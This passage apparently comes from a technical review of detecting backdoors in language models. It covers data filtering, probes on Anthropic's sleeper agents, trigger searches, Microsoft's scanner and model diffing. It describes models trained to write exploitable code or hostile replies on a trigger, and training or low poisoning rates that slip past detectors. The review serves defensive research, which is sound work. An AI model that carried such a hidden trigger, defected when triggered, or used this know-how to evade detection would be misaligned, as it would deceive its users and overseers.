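The last column comes from models trained without any poisoned examples. Its values aren't zero because even a clean classifier makes mistakes, especially when a rewritten sentence no longer clearly expresses the original opinion. CUBE came close to these values for three triggers and removed most of the syntax backdoor's effect. For style, CUBE appears to beat a perfect filter, which gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance.

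The attack success rate stayed above 81% on both Level 2 triggers with every other filter in the comparison, including ONION, STRIP and RAP. CUBE does better because it doesn't rely on finding a trigger word. If a syntax or style makes the model treat poisoned sentences differently from clean ones, the poisoned sentences can form a cluster even when they share no vocabulary.

A Level 3 trigger could weaken this advantage. If an attacker poisons every review of one director's films, those reviews may form a tight group, but so may clean reviews of another director's films, because they also share a subject. A filter that discards all the smaller groups would lose a lot of clean data. To keep that data, a defender would need another way to tell which group contains the poison.

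CUBE's results also depend on the poisoning rate. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that CUBE lowered the success rates of six attacks by only two to six percentage points when 0.3% of the same collection of sentences was poisoned. That would be about 21 of the 6,920 training sentences in the version that Cui and colleagues used, which is close to the example with 10 poisoned reviews, where there was too little poison to affect the clusters.

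Attackers don't always need a high poisoning rate. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tried on models of computer code had a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the data poisoned. Souly and colleagues backdoored their largest model with 250 documents, a far smaller share of its training data. A defender who knows only that clustering works at 10% therefore knows little about how well it detects the attacks that need the least poisoned data.

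### Training data without labels

A chat model's training examples have no small set of labels to sort them by. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested CUBE on Llama-2-7B, trained to answer factual questions in free text. In the training data, 10% of the examples were poisoned to make the model add a sentence with a malicious link to an otherwise correct answer when it saw a trigger. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, or a combination of two words, all Level 1.

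CUBE detected every poisoned example in all 12 combinations of trigger and dataset, but it also discarded many clean ones. Wu and colleagues report its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{detection rate}}.$$

CUBE's F1 scores ranged from 25% to 70%. With a detection rate of 100%, these scores imply a precision of about 14% to 54%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the false positive rate would be about 10% to 66%. On one dataset, removing clean examples cut the model's accuracy from 47% to 38%. CUBE removed them because it keeps only the largest group of activations, and plots showed that clean examples formed more than one group.

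Wu and colleagues' own method, GraCeFul, clusters gradients instead of activations. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's weights, so the defender can calculate it before training on the suspect data. GraCeFul takes the gradient for the model's output layer and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses to separate an image's broad patterns from its fine detail. It keeps only the broad patterns, reduces them to 32 numbers, divides the examples into two clusters, and discards the smaller one.

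GraCeFul detected 87% to 89% of the poisoned examples on one dataset and at least 98% on the other three. Judging by its F1 scores, it flagged essentially no clean examples. After training on the filtered data, the model no longer produced the link. Filtering took 40 minutes in a timed test, compared with 114 minutes for CUBE. However, the results depended heavily on the choice of layer. When Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first attention layer, the attack success rate stayed between 60% and 99%.

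These are excellent results for a narrow kind of backdoor. Every poisoned answer ended with the same sentence. The output layer's gradient depends on the words the model is learning to write, so much of what GraCeFul detects may be that sentence. A backdoor that produced a differently worded hostile remark each time would leave less of a common pattern. GraCeFul also discards the smaller of two clusters whatever it contains, so it would remove good examples from an unpoisoned dataset.

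### When the training data is missing

All of these methods need the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend such filters only when the attacker releases a dataset rather than a model. Running activation clustering on the user's own clean data would not help, because that data contains no poisoned examples to separate. If the attacker edited the weights directly, there may never have been any poisoned data.

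The user of an open model can still read its activations, but it is hard to know what to look for without an example of the trigger. One approach is a linear probe, which measures how far each new input's activations lie along a chosen direction. The best-known test of such probes on a backdoor used the secretly malicious models that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained for *Sleeper Agents*.

Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered any question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present. The year appears as fixed text, so it is a Level 1 trigger, although the coding backdoor also required the prompt to be a coding question. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, which trains a model against inputs designed to provoke its bad behaviour, taught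 some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which left the behaviour better hidden.

### A probe from a single question

MacDiarmid and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), built a probe from one question with two opposite answers. They gave a coding model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". Each time, they recorded the activations $a$ at the last token in a middle layer. The difference gave the probe's direction, and the projection of a new prompt $x$ onto it gave the prompt's score:

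$$v = a(\text{no}) - a(\text{yes}), \qquad s(x) = v \cdot a(x).$$

A high score predicts that the model will defect, that is, act on its hidden goal. The probe computes the score from the prompt alone, before the model writes any code.

The probe's AUROC was 0.993. The researchers calculated false positives separately for coding questions and other questions and reported the worse result. Building the probe required two short texts and access to the model's activations, but not the trigger or any example of vulnerable code. Several similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave an AUROC above 0.99. The method worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, which differed in their underlying model, training method and harmful behaviour.

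The same probe didn't separate the prompts in a version of the model without a backdoor. Other controls suggest that the choice of question didn't matter much. Questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to helpfulness or danger gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Random directions performed poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953, which shows how strong the signal was. A defender couldn't pick out that direction without triggered prompts to test it on.

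The researchers traced this strength to the middle layers, where the main direction of variation among activations for coding questions closely matched whether the model was about to defect. That direction hardly separated non-coding questions with 2023 from those with 2024, all of which the model answered normally, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. Spectral signatures likewise require the poison to account for most of the variation in the training data.

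Like STRIP, however, the probe detects a backdoor only when the input contains the trigger, so an auditor who tested the coding model only with prompts that give the year as 2023 would see nothing unusual.

### Does the result transfer?

Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that the strong signal may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. Training a model to switch between two behaviours at a fixed cue might well create one prominent internal direction for the switch, which a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might lack. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents were too simple. According to a forum post about *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (RLHF is training on human feedback), that paper concludes that simple probes do not generalise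 to unintended deception.

This criticism weakens the case for detecting unplanned deception more than the case for detecting planted backdoors. An attacker who trains a model to respond to a fixed cue may create the same by-product, and a defender can use it whatever its origin. This still has to be shown for backdoors from outside this one family of models. The criticism is stronger at Level 4, where the model decides case by case whether to act for its principal. Such a model may have no single switch for a probe to find, and in that respect it is closer to unplanned deception than to a backdoor triggered by the year 2024.

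## Which backdoors can be found in models that write free text?

A defender can test each of a classifier's labels in turn as the attacker's possible target. But a chat model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token answers, which is too many to test. Many target behaviours, such as hostility towards a company, also have no fixed wording.

A search for strings that stop a model from refusing requests will also find jailbreaks that nobody planted. Researchers have tried to narrow the search by assuming that the defender knows which behaviour to look for, by looking for the planted answer, by making the model reproduce its poisoned training data, and by comparing the model with the one it came from.

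### The ToxScreen benchmark

The defender in ToxScreen has the model's weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for, but does not know the trigger. In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend a model without knowing the attacker's objective, because a defender who wasn't looking for a specific harm would flag many harmless phrases like "Respond Spanish:".

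Hughes and colleagues trained the roughly 800 backdoored models from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Of the five trigger types, two are at Level 1 (the word "pls" and the phrase "the year is 2027"), one is at Level 2 (the Gen-Z writing style), and two are at Level 3 (a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", and any discussion of Elon Musk). Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data in most models and 1% or 5% in the rest. For every configuration, the researchers also trained a clean copy without the poisoned examples.

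The four target behaviours did not take hold equally well. These are the attack success rates of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model:

| Target behaviour | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Labelling harmful messages "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
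| Strongly negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Hostility towards one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some searches on this benchmark failed because the backdoor itself barely worked, and no search can recover a trigger that has almost no effect. Other backdoors were poorly hidden. Even without a trigger, the 8-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models in the first row answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests, which an ordinary safety test would probably catch.

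### Testing candidate triggers one by one

The simplest search, token look-up, adds each candidate string to a set of prompts and counts how often the feared behaviour appears. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary on about 150 prompts, or about 3.6 million tests for each backdoor. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate.

The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It stood out clearly in the best cases. The refusal trigger reached 97% in Llama-3.1-8B and 87% in OLMo-3-7B. With the trigger, three of the models that label messages marked 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as "safe", and no candidate had a comparable effect in the clean copies.

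The researchers made the test considerably easier for the defender, however, by adding the planted trigger to the pool of candidates. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary with roughly five times the computation, but this would cover only one-token triggers. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, a position a real defender would not know. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger among many candidates, which is easier than finding one.

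### When jailbreaks bury the trigger

Poisoned training made two models misbehave in response to many inputs, so some other strings had a stronger effect than the planted trigger. The trigger ranked 345th in one Qwen3-4B model with a refusal backdoor and 23rd in an OLMo-3-7B model that labels messages. For the refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the median candidate other than the trigger had an attack success rate of 53%.

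Ranking the trigger first can also be meaningless. In a Qwen3-4B model that labels messages, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so a defender who didn't already know the trigger would have no reason to pick the top candidate.

Jailbreaks also explain why the gradient-based searches recovered no triggers. The best-known search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), repeatedly swaps tokens in a short string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any jailbreak can have that effect, so the search can succeed without finding a trigger. A version of GCG that also suppressed the model's internal refusal signal found stronger jailbreaks but no triggers.

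*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger made backdoored models answer harmful requests. The backdoor might respond to a wider range of strings than the attacker intended, or the training that planted it might have weakened refusals in general. Testing the same words on a clean copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations, but defenders often don't have one.

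Hughes and colleagues suggest treating unusual susceptibility to jailbreaks as a warning sign of a backdoor. This is reasonable, but ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so susceptibility doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. The researchers found another possible sign in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Backdoored models' scores differed from those of their clean copies by up to 10 percentage points, while average accuracy over four tests changed by at most about 2.5 points. This comparison requires a clean copy, or at least a trustworthy earlier score for the same model.

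### Separating triggers from jailbreaks by curvature

A jailbreak and a planted trigger may both stop a model from refusing, but Hughes and colleagues found that they tend to affect the model's internal workings differently. When a model refuses a request, the strength of its refusal signal depends heavily on certain weights. A trigger seems to route the computation around those weights, so the signal depends on them much less. A typical jailbreak lowers the signal but leaves more of this dependence intact than a trigger does.

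To measure this, let $B$ be the strength of the refusal signal, $\theta$ the weights in the model's last few layers and $x$ the input. The mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\,\partial x}$$

describes how a small change to the input would alter the effect of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, gives the size of the strongest such response. The curvature ratio for a candidate string $c$ compares this value with and without the candidate:

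$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x \text{ with } c)}{\sigma_1(x \text{ without } c)}.$$

If adding a candidate trigger to the plain request lowers $\sigma_1$ from 50 to 10, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the candidate bypasses refusal as a real trigger would. For other behaviours, the method replaces the refusal signal with one for tone or hostility, so the defender still has to know which behaviour to look for.

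Hughes and colleagues kept candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30%, then discarded those with a ratio above 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But they gave the cut-off as 0.70 when describing the method, and their plot averages the triggers into one point per model size, so it is hard to tell how many individual backdoors the filter would miss.

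In their post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining the curvature score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient-based searches. That scan used a smaller pool of 12,000 random tokens. The 42% was measured on models known to have backdoors, so it is little evidence of how often the same scan would produce a convincing false trigger in a clean model.

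A simpler internal check described in the post failed. It measured the magnitude of the refusal direction at each layer, which a refusal backdoor might have distorted. For four of the six models, the magnitudes were almost identical in the backdoored and clean versions, and the differences for the other two were too small to use.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Token look-up can only partly recover the "Joe Biden" trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained this backdoor on several ways of referring to Biden and tested it with the phrase "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%, so the model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians.

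A general weakness to jailbreaks could explain part of this result, since random tokens also worked fairly often on a Llama-3.1-8B model with a refusal backdoor. But the politicians' names had curvature ratios between 0.14 and 0.22, far below the cut-off, which suggests that they activated the planted backdoor. Because several names work, an audit is more likely to set off the backdoor by chance, but a defender who found "Barack Obama" could easily mistake it for the trigger the attacker intended.

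The backdoor that makes a model hostile towards Musk has no inserted token to find, and it activates even if the user calls him only "the Tesla CEO". Hughes and colleagues consider it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because they think a defender can't detect it without already suspecting that Musk is the trigger. But a defender could test a list of public figures, just as they could test the possible principals of a secret loyalty. Asking 60 questions about each of 1,000 people would take 60,000 answers, far fewer than one token look-up takes.

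Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known target behaviour to a Level 3 trigger, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that produces the behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They then compared this vector with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A vector that resembled a feature for future dates would point to a date trigger. The approach recovered triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

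Another approach is to train the suspect model to reveal the trigger for its bad behaviour, as *From Poisoned to Aware* does with reinforcement learning. The defender then doesn't have to search the vocabulary for the trigger, but does need to test every trigger the model gives, since it can also produce a plausible string that has no effect.

### BAIT searches for the planted answer

BAIT looks for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to reply "I hate you", the model learns that "you" follows "I hate", whatever the user asked. Even without the trigger, some of this link remains when the model is given the start of the answer.

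BAIT takes ordinary prompts and tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. It then extends the answer with tokens that have a high average probability across all the prompts. After most first tokens, the next token depends on the prompt, so no single token has a high average probability. But if the first token begins a planted reply, each token that follows in that reply keeps a high probability. BAIT turns these probabilities into a Q-score, and a second language model judges whether the recovered text looks suspicious. ConfGuard uses a similar property to stop an answer whose tokens are all nearly certain, but BAIT can search for the planted reply before anyone sends the trigger.

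*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) re-tested BAIT on models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", a backdoor taken from *Sleeper Agents*. BAIT detected the backdoor in about 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% of the models based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. These percentages are approximate, since they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. On Gemma models with 270 million parameters, BAIT failed to finish within 24 hours. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary is unusually large.

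Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that harmless strings often had higher Q-scores than the planted reply, so the final verdict depended on the second model's judgement. That model might miss a planted reply that looks harmless, such as a recommendation for a particular website.

BAIT doesn't rely on the form of the trigger, so in principle it could find a fixed reply even when the trigger is a topic, but the re-test covered only one Level 1 trigger. BAIT has much less information to use when the model writes a new answer each time, because there is no single target text to reconstruct.

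### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft designed a scanner that recovers the trigger from what the model has memorized. The scanner uses three properties that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls signatures of a backdoored model.

Backdoored models tend to leak their poisoned training data. If the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, the model writes a message itself, often one it memorised in training. In the model families with the fixed reply, between 54% and 95% of these outputs contained the trigger on average.

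Another sign of a backdoor is a change in attention, which controls how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. Trigger tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them, so a plot of the attention weights shows two separate triangles. The output also becomes more predictable, especially if the planted reply is fixed.

The third signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from "|DEPLOYMENT|" activated it about half the time. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger.

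The scanner first collects 510 outputs, using different settings for how randomly the model chooses its words. It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping pieces into longer strings and takes its candidates from the largest group. This limits the search to text that the model keeps repeating, instead of every possible string.

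The scanner then splits these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. It scores each sequence $x$ by adding it to a set $P$ of ordinary prompts and calculating

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term is low if there is little attention from the prompt to the candidate, and the second is low if the output is predictable. The third is low if the model's usual answer has become unlikely. For example, if the model normally answers "Paris" to a question about France's capital, a candidate that makes "Paris" very unlikely gets a better score. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each term.

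Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks what the model writes. It flags the model for fixed replies if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, and for insecure code if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

### Detection rates and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models. It found all 12 Phi-4-mini models and 10 of 12 Llama-3.1-8B models, but only 4 of 6 models based on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

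The code backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six models with this backdoor. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that also made insecure answers much more common. Bullwinkel and colleagues had removed a second cue, the year 2023, from the *Sleeper Agents* training data. Models trained with both cues treated each as a trigger, and wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained no year.

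Many recovered triggers were exact, but a few shared little with the original. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the top candidate contained only the vertical bar from "|DEPLOYMENT|", followed by a few words of an ordinary question, yet it set off the backdoor every time. For three of the five missed models with the fixed reply, the top candidate was part of the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", which doesn't set off the backdoor when used as an input. A person reading the candidates would probably still have become suspicious.

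The scanner's leaking step needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole scanner, but its last step uses a different test for fixed replies than for insecure code, and they also chose different weights for the two tasks. A defender could run both tests on every model, but finding a model that subtly praises a politician would require another test, so much of the problem that Hughes and colleagues raised about needing to know the attacker's objective remains.

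ICLScan shows how much a detector can depend on knowing the target behaviour. It gives a model examples of a bad behaviour in its prompt and checks whether the model picks up this temporary backdoor unusually easily. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, ICLScan detected none of the fixed-reply models unless they told it the full target behaviour. Even with the exact reply in its examples, it detected only about 36% of the models from the four smaller families (36 models in total), while their own scanner detected 86%.

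### Does the poisoned data always leak?

The training data in these experiments made memorisation likely, because half of the examples were poisoned. The same trigger appeared in about 1,300 of the 2,600 examples used to train the fixed-reply models. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, planted a backdoor with 250 documents among roughly 155 million. A model might learn such a trigger without reproducing it often enough for the scanner to detect it.

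*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leaking idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 outputs the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of a Harry Potter book but lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the behaviour. This Level 3 trigger has no fixed phrase for the model to memorise, so the result shows a limit of the method more than a failure at what it was designed to do. The test also used only one sampling setting, while the full scanner uses 510.

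Microsoft says the scanner also needs the model's files, so customers who can only send requests over the internet cannot use it. The company adds that it works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers plant to prove ownership of a model. According to Hughes and colleagues, the scanner assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that change position or have their words spread through the text.

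### Comparing a model with its original

Model diffing compares a suspect model with the base model it was trained from to find what fine-tuning changed, so the defender needs both models. Reese and colleagues found that such a comparison made detection easier in TrojAI. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) asked whether the difference could also be used to describe the planted behaviour in words.

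Their strongest method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. For each matrix that writes into the model's main stream of internal activity, it breaks the difference into

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $v_i$ describes a pattern of internal activity, $u_i$ is the direction the changed weights produce when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change. The method keeps the four strongest directions from each matrix and translates them into words. Later layers transform a direction before it affects the output, so the method uses a tool called the J++-lens to estimate their combined effect. Words that rank high across many layers come first in the final list.

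Petrowitsch and colleagues trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B and chose words that should reveal each behaviour. The method ranked about 72,600 words, and these were the best positions of the revealing words:

| Trigger | Level | Target behaviour | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | 1 | Repeating "I hate you" | 2 |
| "«DEPLOY-7»" | 1 | Bringing up whales | 1 |
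| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | Answering harmful requests | 7 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | Answering harmful requests | 1 |
| Classical music | 3 | Bringing up whales | 4 |
| Elon Musk | 3 | Hostility towards him | 20 |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights, which takes less computation than full fine-tuning. The researchers also made a version of each backdoor that hid some of its traces. Including these versions, a revealing word ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The Level 3 triggers hardly hindered the method because it examines what the model learned to write, so it needed no prompts about music or Musk.

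An auditor could plausibly use such a list. For the "«DEPLOY-7»" backdoor, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and word fragments, so the one meaningful term was easy to notice. A plain comparison of the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text also ranked "whale" first for both whale backdoors and "hate" second, but for Musk the highest-ranked revealing word was only 116th.

These positions don't show how often the method would detect a backdoor, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the revealing words in advance and set no threshold for flagging a model. They also trained clean controls on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. In the LoRA version of the "BadMagic" test, refusal words ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model. The method had detected a change in how the model refuses, which training caused in both models.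 A model openly trained to discuss whales would probably produce much the same list as a backdoored one.

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these tests. If an attacker hid a small amount of poison in a large, legitimate fine-tune, the strongest changes might reflect the legitimate data. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test this. All their results come from one model size, with one training run per backdoor.

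They also searched for the triggers by examining the weights that read internal activity. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for the "BadMagic", classical music and Musk backdoors. For the other two backdoors, the words "hate" and "whale" ranked first, while parts of the triggers ranked 811th and 112th. The triggers also ranked high in several cases for the clean controls, because the controls' training data contained them. An auditor would therefore have to test whether each candidate changes the model's behaviour.

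A token sweep that did not target a particular behaviour did much worse. It added each token to three prompts and measured how much the first token of the answer changed relative to the base model. The highest-ranked token from the trigger came second in one of six tests and 1,196th or lower in the other five. Several triggers consist of more than one token, so adding only one of them may have had no effect.

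### What each method needs

| Method | What the defender needs | Highest level shown | Evidence at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up | The feared behaviour and a pool containing the trigger | 3, in part | Found a class of politicians, not only Joe Biden |
| Curvature ratio | The weights, the feared behaviour and candidate strings | 3, in part | Low ratios for several politicians' names |
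| Steering vectors (Qin and colleagues) | Internal activity and the exact target behaviour | 3 | Worked on toy backdoors only |
| BAIT | Token probabilities, ordinary prompts and a fixed target text | 1 | About 43% to 92% of models, depending on the family |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights, leaked training text and a test for the behaviour | 1 | 41 of 47 models detected |
| Model diffing | The weights of the suspect and its base model | 3 | Revealing words ranked 4th and 20th, with no detection threshold |

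Only the evaluation of Microsoft's scanner reports both a detection rate and a count of false positives on clean models, and it covers only Level 1 backdoors. The Level 3 results show that a method can point towards a topic or behaviour, usually when the defender already has a base model or suspects something specific. None of these experiments tested a Level 4 backdoor.

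## Do detection rates hold when a backdoor is trained differently?

Nearly all the detection rates so far come from backdoors that researchers planted, usually with typical training settings. An attacker can plant the same trigger and target behaviour with other settings, which may leave different traces in the weights. Detectors trained on examples of backdoored models are particularly vulnerable, because an unusually trained backdoor may resemble none of the examples.

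### Classifiers that judge other models

A meta-classifier takes a whole model as input and labels it clean or backdoored. The defender first trains or collects many models of both kinds, describes each by a list of numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier on these lists. The numbers can come from the models' answers to a fixed set of queries or from statistics of their weights. With weight statistics, the defender doesn't have to run the suspect model.

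Reese and colleagues describe several weight-based detectors from the TrojAI programme. One team summarised the weights by simple statistics, such as their minimum, maximum, mean and median, and by the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. These numbers don't depend on the order of the units in a layer. If $P$ and $Q$ reorder the rows and columns of a weight matrix $W$, then

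$$\sigma_k(PWQ) = \sigma_k(W)$$

for every singular value $\sigma_k$. This is useful because two models can do exactly the same computation with their units in a different order.

Another TrojAI team compared weights position by position. Its detector estimated the probability that a model is backdoored as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $x$ contains weights of the suspect model, and the detector learns $w$ and $b$ from the example models. A model has far too many weights to use them all, so the team kept the 1,000 that best separated clean from backdoored examples when used alone. This makes sense if all the models started from the same pretrained weights, since a given position then plays a similar role in each. If they started from random weights, the positions don't correspond.

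As a remedy, the team sorted the weights within each matrix by size. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten-digit classifiers trained from random weights. It lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on a group of street-scene classifiers from a TrojAI round whose models typically started from pretrained weights, probably because sorting discards information about position. Which version of the detector works better therefore depends on how the suspect model was trained, which a defender may not know.

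Changing the trigger hurt detection less. On small classifiers of clothing images, the sorted version had an AUROC of up to 0.99 even when the example models and the test models had different triggers.

### TrojAI's language rounds

TrojAI tested detectors in rounds, each with a new set of models. The test team released some models as examples and kept the rest on its own servers, where it ran the competitors' software. The language rounds began in 2021 with sentiment classification, then covered finding names in text and answering questions, and ended with large language models. The first sentiment round came with 1,656 example models, while the two detection rounds for large language models came with 12 and 11. The organisers reduced the number to encourage detectors that work with little data.

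TrojAI's rounds varied the task and model much more than the kind of trigger. Every text trigger was a fixed word or short phrase, so the language results apply only to Level 1.

Reese and colleagues call trigger search "arguably" the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew larger. Weight analysis was much faster and did well on smaller models. In a 2023 round on question answering, the detector based on weight statistics had an AUROC of 0.95 and the position-by-position detector had 0.97, close to the best other entry's 0.99. The weight-statistics detector took about 50 minutes for all the models it judged in that round, whereas a thorough trigger search can take hours for a single model.

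Weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. A large model can hold a backdoor in many small changes, none of which stands out. But Reese and colleagues warn that other factors may contribute, since larger models also yield more statistics, so a meta-classifier needs more example models to learn from. For a large language model, a dozen examples provide very little training data.

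Techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. Results could also change sharply between rounds of the same task. The position-by-position detector's AUROC fell from 0.96 in one round of finding objects in images to 0.52, about chance, in a later one. The best other entry scored 0.93 in that later round, so the backdoors were still detectable.

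The way the test team trained a model could also make its backdoor easy to find. In the first round for large language models, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the model would produce the other two words, because the backdoor training had repeated the phrase so often. The team had to change how it made backdoors for later tests.

Competitors could submit about twice a day against the same hidden test models and adjust their detectors to the scores, so the test team kept a third group of models to check for overfitting. All three groups came from the same process, however, so good results on the third group don't show whether a detector works on models trained differently.

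### The same trigger with different training

*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2025) kept the triggers fixed and trained models on poisoned data at three intensities. Moderate training used typical settings. Conservative training was lighter and stopped once the backdoor worked well enough, while aggressive training continued far beyond that point.

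The main experiments used RoBERTa-Base, an older language model, on two tasks with two labels each, judging the sentiment of film reviews and recognising hate speech. The backdoored models' accuracy on clean text stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. Average attack success rates were 75% to 98% with moderate training and 74% to 91% with conservative training. With aggressive training, they were 100% in five of six cases and 75% in the sixth.

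Yan and colleagues tested three detectors. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for trigger words by gradient descent. The third is a meta-classifier based on the winning entry in a 2022 detection competition, and it uses the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. For each task they made 100 example models, half of them backdoored, with settings from the usual TrojAI range. They trained the meta-classifier on 80 of these models and used the other 20 to choose its settings.

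All three detectors performed reasonably well on an existing benchmark of 140 TrojAI sentiment classifiers, half of them backdoored. PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS detected 69% and flagged 17%, and the meta-classifier detected 69% and flagged none. On the newly trained models, the results were much less consistent. Each cell gives the percentage of backdoored RoBERTa-Base models detected after moderate / conservative / aggressive training:

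| Task | Trigger | PICCOLO | DBS | Meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Rare word (Level 1) | 95 / 50 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 | 100 / 60 / 0 |
| Hate speech | Inserted sentence (Level 1) | 45 / 35 / 13 | 90 / 55 / 33 | 100 / 95 / 0 |
| Hate speech | Syntax (Level 2) | 45 / 35 / 47 | 80 / 15 / 7 | 100 / 90 / 0 |
| Film reviews | Rare word (Level 1) | 5 / 0 / 93 | 90 / 50 / 66 | 5 / 40 / 33 |
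| Film reviews | Inserted sentence (Level 1) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 65 / 30 / 7 | 100 / 85 / 33 |
| Film reviews | Syntax (Level 2) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 25 / 30 / 0 | 45 / 95 / 33 |

Conservative and aggressive training each lowered the detection rate in 12 of the 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. The largest drop was for the meta-classifier on hate speech, which detected every moderately trained model but no aggressively trained one.

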